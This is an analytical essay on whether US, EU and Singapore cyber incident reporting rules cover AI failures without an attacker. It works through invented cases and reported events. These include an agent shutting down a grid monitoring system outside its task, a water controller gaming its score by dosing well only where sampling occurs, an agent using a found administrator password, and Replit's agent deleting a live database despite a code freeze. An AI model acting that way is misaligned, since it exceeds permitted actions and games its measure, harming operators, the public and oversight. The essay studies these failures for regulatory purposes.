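# Do cyber incident reporting thresholds capture AI failures that are not breaches?

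## Reporting duties and three AI failures with no intruder

Cyber incident reporting rules require organisations to tell a government agency when something goes seriously wrong with their computer systems. Operators of power grids, water systems, hospitals, banks and telephone networks face a growing number of these rules. When the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) proposed a new one covering critical infrastructure as a whole, it counted more than three dozen federal reporting requirements already in force. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the proposed rule was still awaiting White House approval in November. Lawmakers wrote many of these requirements with an attacker in mind.

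The same operators now run AI systems that can fail without an attacker. Software sent to repair one machine can switch off another, and a model that worked well in January can work badly by August. Do reporting duties built around attacks bring such failures to a government's notice? A workshop report on AI in critical infrastructure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) left almost the same question open. It called for clarity on what counts as an AI incident, which incidents operators should report, at what threshold, and whether the existing cyber channels are good enough.

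The answer matters because a government has few ways to learn of these failures other than mandatory reports. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes them as drawing on press coverage and submissions from the public. A blackout makes the news, but a hospital model that misses a few more patients each month probably does not, and the patients have no way of knowing that a model was involved. Operators can also report voluntarily, and CISA encourages them to, but voluntary sharing had not given the federal government a full picture even of cyberattacks. While preparing the 2022 statute behind the pending rule, Congress noted that no single agency could see all the attacks on US critical infrastructure. Those attacks at least had well-established sharing channels, and CSET found no equivalent for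 AI. Without a legal duty to report, knowledge of an AI failure will most likely stay inside the company that had it.

### What the reports are for

According to CISA's short account of the statute, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)*, the agency can use a report to help the victim, look for trends across sectors, and warn other organisations before the same thing happens to them. In its longer 2024 proposal, CISA added assessing vulnerabilities and countermeasures, doing research, and supporting federal efforts to disrupt attackers.

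Incident reports can help warn other operators about AI failures as well as break-ins. When one operator reports a break-in, the agency can tell the rest which flaw the attackers used. An AI fault can also appear in many places, with no attacker involved. If two water utilities buy the same faulty controller with the same settings, both have the fault, and a warning helps the second as much as news of an attack would. Vendors could also warn operators privately. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries advise operators to demand that vendors disclose any indication that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. But this works only if the vendor has noticed the problem, and it does not inform the government.

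CISA argued in its proposal that it needed a large number of reports from many sectors to tell a coordinated campaign from isolated incidents, and that it was more worried about receiving too few reports than too many. AI failures with no intruder have no campaign behind them, but they may share a cause that many reports could reveal. Some harms also seem insignificant individually but are severe in aggregate, which Sidhu and colleagues record as one of the arguments for wide reporting duties.

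Accountability is the purpose of reporting that changes most when there is no attacker. In the congressional record that CISA cites, the people to hold accountable are the attackers. Sidhu and colleagues also list accountability among the benefits of reporting AI incidents, along with finding causes and preventing a repeat, but without an attacker, it falls on the companies that built and ran the system. A company would probably read the rule more narrowly when its own model fails than when it is the victim of a break-in, because it is closer to reporting itself.

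CISA wrote in 2024 that a reporting rule's purpose affects who reports, which incidents, how fast, with what content and to whom. The web form it introduced in November 2026 illustrates this. According to Mascellino, the form has questions on malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and it uses ATT&CK, a catalogue of adversary behaviour, to describe what happened. An operator whose own software had misread its task would have trouble filling it in.

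### The five parts of a reporting trigger

A reporting trigger is the set of conditions that must all be met before the law requires an organisation to report an event. The conditions differ from rule to rule, but they cover the same five points: who must report, the kind of event, the damage, the severity, and when the event became known.

Rules usually define *who must report* by listing the kinds of organisation they cover. Some of the US rules that CISA surveyed cover a particular industry, such as commercial nuclear power. Others cover organisations in any sector that share a trait, such as holding more than a set quantity of certain chemicals. AI complicates this a little, because the company that could explain a failure may be a software supplier that is not on any list.

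A reporting rule can cover only attacks, any outage, or any malfunction of a given type of equipment. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, propose six types of AI incident for networks such as telecoms and energy, and a security breach is only one of them. The others are network disruption, degraded service quality, AI mismanagement (faulty decisions or misallocated resources), operational failure, and failure to predict maintenance needs. They record the cause separately from the type, so a voltage fluctuation counts as degraded service whether a hacker or a faulty model caused it. A legal rule can instead make the cause part of its definition of a reportable event, so that whether the same fluctuation must be reported depends on who or what caused it.

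*What damage* specifies what must be harmed (data, a service, equipment or people) and whether the harm must actually occur. Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether it must. Sidhu and colleagues classify the OECD and EU AI Act definitions as depending on harm that has occurred, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near harm. Older high-risk industries systematically collect near misses, events that could have caused reportable harm but did not, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

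The severity threshold is the amount of harm or disruption an event must cause before it has to be reported, and its wording varies widely across rules. Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) lists the terms the US Department of Homeland Security found when it reviewed the federal rules in 2023. They include "serious impact", "substantial loss" and "disruption", with some rules requiring only the possibility of an adverse effect. Another law firm's alert on the same review, *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*, adds that agencies interpret these terms differently.

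*Known since when* determines when the reporting deadline starts to run. Deadlines across US federal rules range from one hour to 60 days. Under the 2022 US statute, an operator will have 72 hours from the time it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so an operator that never forms that belief never has to report. With AI, that belief often begins with a person. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

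An event must meet every condition to be reportable, so any repair to a rule has to start from the condition that the event failed. If a rule excludes a failure because nobody attacked, halving the severity threshold will not bring it in. Removing the attack requirement would still leave out a failure that the operator has not noticed.

### The terms

Security law protects three properties of information and the systems that hold it. Confidentiality means that data stays private, integrity means that nobody changes it improperly, and availability means that people can use it when they need it. In their 2025 guidance, the nine agencies distinguish this kind of security from safety, by which they mean the physical safety of people and property. A water treatment plant, for example, can keep its data private, accurate and available and still produce unsafe water.

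Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, breakers and turbines. The agencies take their definition from the US standards institute NIST, and it also covers building management and fire control systems. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or changing settings, to complete a task. The agencies stress in their definition that an agent can start those actions autonomously. This distinguishes it from a model that only prints a recommendation for a human to follow or ignore.

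An AI system has an unintended goal when it pursues an aim that its operator did not want. Specification gaming is scoring well on the stated measure of success while failing at what the measure was meant to capture. The two are not sharply distinct, but in specification gaming the measure is at fault, whereas an agent with an unintended goal may have gone beyond a sensible instruction. Quiet degradation is a gradual loss of a model's accuracy or reliability with no single event that marks it. The agencies describe its most common form as model drift, in which the data a model receives comes to differ from the data it was trained on, for instance because the operator has changed a production process.

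The agencies that advise operators already recognize failures like these. When they introduce the risks of AI in operational technology, they give the examples of process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes. They also tell operators to plan for AI system failures as well as malicious activity against AI systems.

### Four constructed cases

The cases below are invented, and simplified so that each tests a different part of a reporting trigger. Cases A, B and C involve no intruder, while Case D includes one as a control.

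In **Case A**, a company that operates high-voltage transmission lines assigns an AI agent to fix a stalled data feed. The agent logs in with its own valid account. While working on the feed, it classifies another running system as unnecessary and shuts it down, and the control room loses all monitoring for 40 minutes. No customer loses power, but staff could not have seen a line overloading during that time. Nobody stole a password or planted malware. The account had the technical rights to stop the system, but no one had asked the agent to stop it.

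The case goes slightly beyond what the agencies described as typical in 2025. They described AI agents as operating mainly in business networks, with simpler predictive models nearer the equipment. But a data feed can connect business networks to the equipment, and an agent repairing such a feed needs access to both ends.

**Case B: the water controller.** A water utility lets an AI controller set its chemical doses. The controller's score falls with each alarm and with each unit of chemical it uses. An alarm sounds only when a sensor at one of certain sampled points gives a reading outside a set band. The water anywhere else does not affect the score. The easiest way to score well is to keep the sampled points inside the band and use less chemical everywhere else. The controller does this for nine weeks, while water in other parts of the network drifts off target.

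The readings are all genuine, since the controller has not tampered with any sensor or record. It has only learned where the utility measures. A manager would see fewer alarms and a lower chemical bill. The harm depends on how far the water quality drifts and who drinks the water, which the case does not specify. The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop. In this case, that person would have needed to check something other than the dashboard to notice the problem.

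**Case C: the hospital model.** A hospital uses a model to flag patients who are about to deteriorate. At validation, its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 80%. The hospital has 100 true cases a month, so staff should expect the model to miss 20 a month at first. Sensitivity then falls by 2.5 percentage points a month for eight months. The figures in the table are averages, so some include half a case.

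| Month | Sensitivity | Cases missed | Extra misses that month | Extra misses so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5% | 22.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 75% | 25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 72.5% | 27.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 70% | 30 | 10 | 25 |
| 5 | 67.5% | 32.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 65% | 35 | 15 | 52.5 |
| 7 | 62.5% | 37.5 | 17.5 | 70 |
| 8 | 60% | 40 | 20 | 90 |

The total is 2.5 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 2.5 × 36 = 90 extra missed cases, on top of the 160 that a model holding steady at 80% would have missed over the same period. By the eighth month the model misses twice as many patients as it did at validation, yet no month stands out from the one before. With 100 cases and a 20% miss rate, chance alone typically moves the monthly count by about four up or down, so even a hospital that counted misses would not notice the first month's 2.5 extra. A missed flag does not always lead to a death, because nurses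 and doctors will catch some of these patients by other means. Nobody can say afterwards with much confidence which of the 90 were harmed because the model missed them.

In **Case D, the break-in**, an AI agent working for one company breaks into the computer systems of another, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. The second company has an intruder in the ordinary sense, even though the intruder is software and perhaps no person told it to attack. If a rule covers Case D but not A, B and C, the lack of an intruder in those three cases is a plausible reason. If the rule doesn't cover Case D either, some other condition excludes it. Both companies might owe a report, and a rule can bind either one without binding the other.

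## Rules that require an unauthorised act

A broad range of US infrastructure operators will soon come under an authority-based rule, which applies only if someone or something acted without permission or with malice. The rule will implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), and the Act itself covers an event only if it happened "without lawful authority". A break-in plainly meets that condition, but it is much less clear that an AI agent's actions do when the operator installed the agent, gave it an account and set it to work.

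### How CIRCIA defines a cyber incident

Under CIRCIA, a company must report a "covered cyber incident", which CISA proposes to define as any "substantial cyber incident" at a company the rule covers. A substantial cyber incident is a "cyber incident" that does enough damage.

The requirement that an act be unauthorised comes from the definition of "cyber incident", the term on which the other definitions build. The U.S. Code bases this definition on its general definition of "incident" but excludes events that only threaten to cause harm. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) describes a cyber incident as an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system, or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) counts industrial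 control systems as information systems, so the term covers a pump controller as well as an email server.

This wording does not require an attacker or malice, and an "occurrence" need not be deliberate. But Congress did not define "lawful authority", and the surrounding definitions suggest that Congress had intruders in mind. In the same part of the U.S. Code, a cybersecurity threat is an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm a system, and a supply chain compromise is something an adversary can exploit. Congress also told CISA to consider how likely a malicious actor is to target companies when choosing which ones to cover. Reports must describe the vulnerabilities exploited, the tactics used and the suspected culprits, but only "where applicable", which leaves some room for incidents with no culprit.

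Congress already had a wider definition than CIRCIA's in the statute on federal agencies' own information security (U.S. Code, 2020). That statute has the same clause about lawful authority, but it also counts occurrences that violate the law or a security policy. CIRCIA has no equivalent provision. The Department of Homeland Security's rules for its contractors, under *Definitions*, also include violations of acceptable use policies. Case A would easily count under a policy-violation test if the transmission company had a written policy against agents stopping systems outside their task.

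### "Regardless of cause"

CISA's proposed definition of a substantial cyber incident includes any cyber incident "regardless of cause", but an event must lack lawful authority to count as a cyber incident. A fault or mistake therefore does not necessarily qualify, even if it has the same effect as an attack.

CISA added the phrase partly so that operators would treat the attacks mentioned in the statute (denial of service, ransomware and the exploitation of previously unknown software flaws) as examples and not as a complete list. An attack that uses a well-known flaw can also trigger the duty to report. CISA also wanted to hear about attacks that reach an operator through its cloud provider or another supplier, and it warned of a "blind spot" if operators did not have to report attacks that started elsewhere. "Cause" in this passage means the route that an incident took, so the phrase does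 not extend the duty to an operator's own software failing on its own.

### When the operator does not know the cause

In the first hours after an outage, an operator often cannot tell an attack from a fault. CISA therefore made the duty to report depend on what the operator knows. An operator that is certain of the cause has to report only if the incident was "perpetrated without lawful authority", but an operator that is unsure has to report if the damage is serious enough and it reasonably believes the incident may have been unauthorised. CISA reasoned that it could not warn other companies in time if each victim waited for confirmation.

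CISA's explanation is slightly inconsistent about how strong the operator's belief must be. One sentence requires the operator to believe that activity without lawful authority caused the damage, but a few lines later the operator only has to believe that it may have. The weaker requirement fits CISA's reasoning better and would cover more AI failures, at least at first.

In Case A, nobody knows at first why the control room's screens are blank. An unexplained loss of monitoring at a transmission company is a reasonable ground for suspecting an intruder, so the 72-hour period may well start. If engineers find the agent's shutdown command in the logs that afternoon, the company can conclude that it owes no report because the agent was its own. If the logs are poor and the suspicion lasts for three days, the company has to report.

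Oddly, CISA would hear more about agents from companies that cannot trace what their agents do. A company that reported a suspected attack and later found that an agent was the cause would probably have to tell CISA, because the statute requires prompt updates when substantial new information appears. Cases B and C are unlikely to be reported this way, because a chemical bill that falls for nine weeks, or a model that misses a few more patients each month, gives little reason to suspect an intruder.

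### The good-faith exclusion

Congress told CISA to exclude an event that otherwise meets the definition if it was "perpetrated in good faith by an entity in response to a specific request" from the owner or operator of the information system. The exclusion covers, for example, a penetration test that goes wrong after a company hires specialists to attack its own systems. It also covers events caused by security researchers who look for flaws under a company's published programme, as long as the company gave permission before they found the flaw.

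Another of CISA's examples is much closer to an AI failure. A service provider, working within the terms of its contract with an operator, unintentionally misconfigures one of the operator's devices and causes a service outage. The operator does not have to report the incident. The same reasoning seems to apply if the provider's AI agent makes that mistake on the same device under the same contract.

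The exclusion can also apply to companies that did not make the request. CISA reads it as requiring a request from the owner or operator of the system where the incident began. That may be a cloud provider rather than the infrastructure company that suffers the consequences. In CISA's example, a provider authorises a test on its own software, and the test accidentally takes down a service that its customers depend on. Neither the provider nor the customers would have to report. The same reasoning might cover a cloud provider whose maintenance agent, following the provider's instructions, takes down a service that several hospitals use.

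An operator that shuts down part of its own network to contain ransomware still has to report, even though it ordered the shutdown in good faith, because the shutdown would not have happened without the attack. If an AI agent disrupts a plant while responding to a real intrusion, the operator would presumably have to report that too, for the same reason.

The exclusion also complicates the meaning of "lawful authority". By definition, a cyber incident lacks lawful authority. If everything a contractor did on a client's behalf had lawful authority, its mistakes would never be cyber incidents, and Congress would have had no reason to exclude them. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. This suggests that work done in good faith at a client's request can still jeopardise a system without lawful authority. The inference is not very strong, because drafters sometimes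 add redundant exclusions to be safe. For example, CISA proposed a separate exclusion for lawful government activity, such as a search under a warrant, and said this was partly to clarify what the definition already meant.

### What Congress fixed, and where the rule stands

Some of these elements come from Congress and others from CISA, and CISA can change only its own.

| Element | Who set it | Can CISA drop it? |
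|---|---|---|
| The event happened "without lawful authority" | Congress | No |
| The harm is actual and not merely imminent | Congress | No |
| Exclusion for good-faith acts at the owner's specific request | Congress | No |
| 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Congress | No |
| "Regardless of cause" | CISA, building on the statute's examples | Yes |
| Guidance on incidents with an unknown cause | CISA, interpreting "reasonably believes" | It can revise it |
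| The contractor's misconfiguration as an example of good faith | CISA | Yes |

CISA therefore cannot turn CIRCIA into a cause-neutral rule, but it could clarify how the law applies to AI agents. It could explain, for instance, that an agent acting outside its assigned task lacks lawful authority, or that the contractor example does not extend to autonomous software. Other regulators have more freedom, because Congress specified that CIRCIA does not limit their power to regulate an organisation's cybersecurity.

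Voluntary reporting only partly fills the gap. CIRCIA extends its legal protections to companies that report "cyber incidents" voluntarily. According to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026), these protections include exemption from freedom-of-information requests and a ban on using a report's contents for regulatory enforcement. But a company whose agent acted with lawful authority has not had a cyber incident, so its lawyers could not be sure that the protections applied. The company could still seek confidentiality under a separate federal programme for infrastructure information, which Mascellino describes as open to voluntary reporters.

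CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for issuing the final rule. In February 2026, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Rulemaking; Town Hall Meetings* invited companies to town hall meetings on refining the proposal's "scope and burden". At the meetings, held in June, several participants complained that the incident definition would produce too many reports. Fein and colleagues note that CISA did not commit to changing the definition, though officials repeatedly asked for specific language. This pressure for a narrower rule makes it less likely that CISA used the revision to include failures without an attacker.

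CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and Mascellino found it still pending on 10 November. The review can take up to 90 days, so it could last until the end of December. Wiley Rein (2026) pointed out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the draft was not public, so nobody outside government could tell how much CISA had changed the proposal. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

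### Does an operator's own agent act with authority?

A company that wanted to avoid reporting Case A could make the following argument:

1. An event is a cyber incident only if it jeopardises a system without lawful authority.
2. The owner of a system decides who has authority over it.
3. The transmission company owned the monitoring system and gave the agent an account with the technical right to stop it.
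4. Whatever an agent does through an account its owner gave it, within that account's technical rights, it does with authority.
5. The agent stopped the system in exactly that way.
6. So the shutdown was not a cyber incident, and the company owes no report.

The first premise comes from the statute, and the third and fifth are facts of the case. The second seems reasonable when the only system affected belongs to the operator. The argument depends almost entirely on the fourth, which treats what an account is able to do as the same as what its user is allowed to do.

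People do not usually equate having access with having authority. A plumber with a key to a house may not read the owner's letters. CISA seems to make the same distinction. One of its examples of a likely reportable incident is the intentional removal of sensitive data "in an unauthorized manner for an unauthorized purpose", including by downloading it to a flash drive, which an employee with a valid login could do. In the contractor example, CISA also specifies that the contractor is acting within the parameters of the contract, which would be unnecessary if a working password were enough to make an act authorised. By this standard, the agent in Case A had authority to repair the feed but not to shut down anything else.

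US computer crime law offers analogies that support either side. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department forbade using it for that purpose. The test was whether the relevant part of the computer was open or closed to him. This favours the company in Case A, since the system was open to the agent's account.

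*United States v. Thomas* (2017) may be a closer analogy to Case A than *Van Buren*, because the agent switched something off, whereas Van Buren obtained information. In *Thomas*, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who had sabotaged his employer's systems before leaving. He had full administrator rights, and deleting files was part of his job, but the court held that he had caused damage "without authorization" because nobody had permitted that damage. CIRCIA's wording is also closer to *Thomas*, since it concerns jeopardising a system rather than entering one.

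Neither case settles what CIRCIA means, because both concern a criminal statute with different wording. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court worried about making criminals of people who break workplace computer rules. A reporting duty doesn't create that risk, so a court could read CIRCIA more broadly. But Thomas knew that his employer would object. It isn't obvious that the same is true of the agent in Case A, and an ordinary mistake by an authorised worker seems different from sabotage.

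The company's critics would go too far if they argued that nobody authorised the *jeopardy*, because nobody authorises a power supply to burn out either. On that reading, every hardware failure that takes down a server would lack lawful authority, and CISA's distinction between reportable and non-reportable known causes would hardly matter. CISA's word "perpetrated" suggests that there must be some conduct to which permission could apply. An agent's shutdown command is more like conduct than a burnt-out power supply is, but the argument has to rest on the agent exceeding its task, not merely on a bad result.

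#### An agent that widens its own permissions

Suppose the agent's account in Case A had not been able to stop the other system, and the agent had found an administrator's password in a configuration file and used it. Premise 3 would be false, and the company's argument would fail even under *Van Buren*, because the agent would have entered a part of the computer that its owner had closed to it. This is about the clearest way for an operator's own agent to act without lawful authority, and it requires no outsider.

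Whether the act was unauthorised is less clear if the company had given the agent an account that could change permissions, as administrators' accounts often can. The agent might use a right it already had to grant itself a new one. A test based on technical rights would treat almost anything it did as authorised. A company that gave its agents very broad permissions would have fewer reportable incidents than one that restricted them carefully, although its agents could do more damage. This seems to me a good reason for CISA to define authority by the assigned task.

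#### Whether an agent can act in good faith

If the agent did exceed its authority, the company could still turn to the good-faith exclusion, but two of its terms are hard to apply to an AI agent. The exclusion covers acts by an "entity". Elsewhere in these statutes the word refers to companies, governments and other organisations, and nothing suggests that Congress meant it to include software. "Good faith" normally describes an honest state of mind, and a compliance officer facing a 72-hour deadline should not have to decide whether an AI agent has one.

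The natural solution is to treat the agent as a tool and apply the exclusion to the company using it. When a supplier runs the agent under contract, the operator has made the request and the supplier is the entity that must have acted in good faith. This is the same as CISA's contractor example, except that the contractor uses an AI agent. When the operator runs the agent itself, the exclusion is hard to apply, because the operator would have to be both the one making the request and the entity responding to it. An operator could therefore have a stronger claim to the exclusion for an outage caused by a supplier's agent than for the same outage caused by its own.

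The exclusion also requires the request to be "specific", and a request specific enough to qualify will often not cover what the agent did wrong. For example, "repair this data feed" is specific, but it does not ask the agent to stop another system. A broader instruction such as "keep the network running efficiently" might cover the shutdown, but it is hardly specific.

On balance, the company in Case A could defend a decision not to report, and without guidance many companies probably would decide not to. I don't think the argument is sound, because premise 4 is weak. But the company would apply the argument itself, usually in private, and CISA could disagree only if it learned about the event some other way.

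### Two failures with valid credentials

Events resembling Case A have already happened outside critical infrastructure. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. The interruption affected a tool customers use to track their cloud spending in one region of mainland China.

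Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of the cause. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". It also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon may well be right about the engineering, but its explanation also matters legally under a rule like CIRCIA, because permissions broader than expected let an account do things its owner didn't intend. A company could call the deletion authorised because the account had the necessary permissions, or unauthorised because nobody had meant to grant them. Its description of the cause would largely determine whether it had to report.

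In the other failure, in July 2025, an AI agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working in development could not reach live data.

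The argument that the act was unauthorised is stronger here than in the AWS outage, because the owner had expressly forbidden it. The exclusion for good-faith acts would also be hard to apply, since the agent did the opposite of what Lemkin requested. But the agent had working access to the database throughout, and Replit responded by changing that access. Neither failure involved a stolen password, so a rule based only on credentials would have missed both.

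### The same condition in other rules

US grid operators report under a different test. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory reliability standards for the grid, defines a cyber security incident in its glossary as "a malicious act or suspicious event" that compromises or disrupts certain protected systems, or attempts to. Its standard CIP-008 requires operators to report serious incidents within an hour of identifying them. The definition does not mention permission, and whether an event was authorised does not settle whether it was suspicious.

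In Case A, the blank screens would be suspicious while nobody could explain them. Once engineers traced the shutdown to a repair agent, it would be neither malicious nor, on most readings, suspicious. Whether the company must report therefore depends on how quickly it works out what happened, as it does under CISA's approach to unknown causes. A company that finds the agent's command quickly may never have to report, because the one-hour deadline starts only when the operator has identified a reportable incident.

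The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, interprets similar words differently. Its 2023 rule requires companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident, which it defines as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through their information systems that jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability. When it adopted the rule, the SEC said it generally regards an accidental occurrence as unauthorised, even if nobody acted maliciously. It gave the example of a company that accidentally exposes customer data.

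Under that reading, Case A probably involves an unauthorised occurrence. This is not certain, because the accident in the SEC's example lets unauthorised outsiders see the data, but the SEC's general statement about accidents has no such limit. A 40-minute loss of monitoring may not matter to the investors the rule serves, but that is a question of severity. The SEC counts accidents as unauthorised, whereas under CIRCIA an operator need not report a contractor's accident. The word "unauthorised" does not by itself exclude AI failures, and much depends on how each agency defines it.

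Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, which covers owners of critical information infrastructure, defines a cybersecurity incident as an act or activity that is "carried out without lawful authority" on or through a computer and that harms or endangers cybersecurity. The authority condition is the same as CIRCIA's, but the wording is narrower because an "act or activity" requires conduct, while CIRCIA's "occurrence" might not. A shutdown command issued by an AI agent would probably qualify as an activity, but a model's slow loss of accuracy would be hard to describe as one.

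### The four cases on authority alone

The table shows how each rule's wording on authority, malice or suspicion applies to the four cases, assuming that the rule covers the organisation concerned and that the damage is serious enough. In Case D, that organisation is the company whose systems the agent entered.

| Case | CIRCIA | NERC CIP-008 | SEC | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the grid agent | Arguable; probably no report once the cause is known | Only while unexplained | Probably meets the test | Arguable |
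| B: the water controller | Fails | Fails | Doubtful | Fails |
| C: the hospital model | Fails | Fails | Doubtful | Fails |
| D: the break-in | Meets the test | Meets the test | Meets the test | Meets the test |

The meaning of authority for an AI agent matters much only in Case A. If CISA tied authority to the assigned task, the shutdown would be unauthorised, and the company would have to rely on the awkward good-faith exclusion. If authority means technical permission, the company could confirm from its logs that the shutdown was authorised, and the rule would not cover it.

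In Case B, the utility asked the controller to set chemical doses, and the controller had permission to set every dose it did. The fault is in the score, which the utility chose. Redefining authority by task would not help, and might even strengthen the utility's position, because the controller never left its task. The SEC's view of accidents gives the best argument for including the case, but it is hard to call nine weeks of normal operation an accident.

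An unauthorised act is even harder to find in Case C. The hospital model works the same way in August as it did in January, but the patients no longer resemble those it was trained on. Only some sign of tampering, such as unexplained changes to the patient data, would give the hospital reason to believe that someone may have acted without authority. Without such a sign, a rule that requires an unauthorised act does not cover the 90 extra missed patients, and a larger number would not change that.

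Case D meets the condition even though the intruder is software, because the second company never gave the agent permission and the first company could not give it on the second's behalf. A US federal judge reasoned similarly in March 2026 when granting Amazon a preliminary order against the AI company Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The judge found that Amazon was likely to win. An appeals court soon put the order on hold, so it is only an indication of how courts may reason. Case D is simpler than the Amazon case because nobody with any right to the second company's systems had let the agent in. CIRCIA's "occurrence" does not require a human culprit, so the second company need not establish whether a person told the agent to attack.

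## Rules that apply whatever the cause

Many operators never have to decide whether their AI agent had authority, because they are also subject to a cause-neutral rule. This kind of rule requires them to report an effect, such as an outage, whether an attack, a fault or a mistake caused it. EU infrastructure operators, US banks, US telephone and electricity companies, and network operators in China all have such duties.

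Rules that apply whatever the cause are the best argument that existing law already covers AI failures. If an AI agent shuts down a bank's payment system, customers lose the same service as in a cyberattack, and the bank has to report the loss on the same terms. The company in Case A argues that the agent used an account with the necessary rights, but this does not help it under a rule that has no authority condition. Lawmakers didn't have to foresee AI agents, because they never listed the causes that count.

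Under these rules, companies report incidents that involve no attacker. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 report on major ICT related incidents* (2026) covers the first year of mandatory reports under the EU's rules for financial firms. According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, only 10% of the reported incidents were related to cybersecurity, and the main causes were system failures and external events.

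### Three EU laws

The European Union's NIS2 Directive (2022) covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, drinking water, health and telecoms. It defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of the services that computer systems offer. Authenticity means that data comes from its stated source. The definition has no condition about permission or intent. Under the directive's preamble, organisations should protect their systems from system failures and human error as well as malicious acts, so a fault or an operator's mistake can qualify.

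Under NIS2, malice is relevant only to the content of the report. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, indicating, where applicable, whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of becoming aware. A final report, due within a month of that notification, must give the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident. By contrast, under the US statute CIRCIA, an operator that is certain nobody acted without authority does not have to report the incident. Under NIS2, notifying must not in itself increase an organisation's liability, which should make it a little easier for a company to report a failure of its own system.

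Financial firms in the EU follow a separate regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA defines an incident related to information and communication technology (ICT) as one or more connected events, "unplanned" by the firm, that undermine the security of its systems and harm its data or services. It defines a cyber-attack separately, as a malicious ICT-related incident, so the general term must include incidents without malice.

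"Unplanned" is much easier to apply to an AI agent than "without lawful authority". A bank may have given its agent authority to restart a server but not have planned a restart at noon on payday. The term is harder to apply if an agent schedules an overnight shutdown and an employee approves the schedule without reading it, because the bank could call that shutdown planned. But if the shutdown also took down a service that nobody expected it to affect, that further outage would still be unplanned on any natural reading.

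DORA also requires firms to analyse the causes of a major incident that disrupts their core activities. All but the smallest firms must tell the authorities, if asked, what they changed afterwards. A supervisor who suspects an AI system was involved can therefore ask for more information than the original report contained.

The third law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022, accompanies NIS2 and covers dangers such as floods, accidents and sabotage. It defines an incident as an event that significantly disrupts an essential service or could do so, and the definition does not mention computers. The first notification is normally due within 24 hours and must include any available information that helps the authority understand the incident's nature, cause and possible consequences.

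This definition seems well suited to AI failures because it depends on the service and not on the state of any computer. The directive does not apply to matters that NIS2 covers, however, and it exempts banks and digital infrastructure from its reporting duty. It is most useful when an AI failure disrupts a service but falls outside NIS2 because data and computer systems are intact. Few companies have much experience with it yet. EU countries had until July 2026 to identify the organisations it covers, and each organisation's duties begin ten months after it is notified, so many will not have to report until 2027.

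### The US bank rule

US bank regulators considered excluding faults from their notification rule but decided against it, for reasons given in the OCC, Federal Reserve Board and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021). A bank must notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a "notification incident", which is a computer-security incident that has materially disrupted or degraded the bank's operations, or is reasonably likely to do so. A computer-security incident is an occurrence that causes actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information.

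Two commenters asked the agencies to leave out incidents with non-malicious causes. The agencies replied that the definition covers incidents "from whatever cause". They also considered a narrower definition of "cybersecurity incident" from the standards institute NIST, but concluded that it would exclude too much. One of their examples of a notification incident is "a failed system upgrade or change that results in widespread user outages". A commenter objected that a failed upgrade is not technically a security incident, and the agencies answered that this reading focused too narrowly on malicious incidents.

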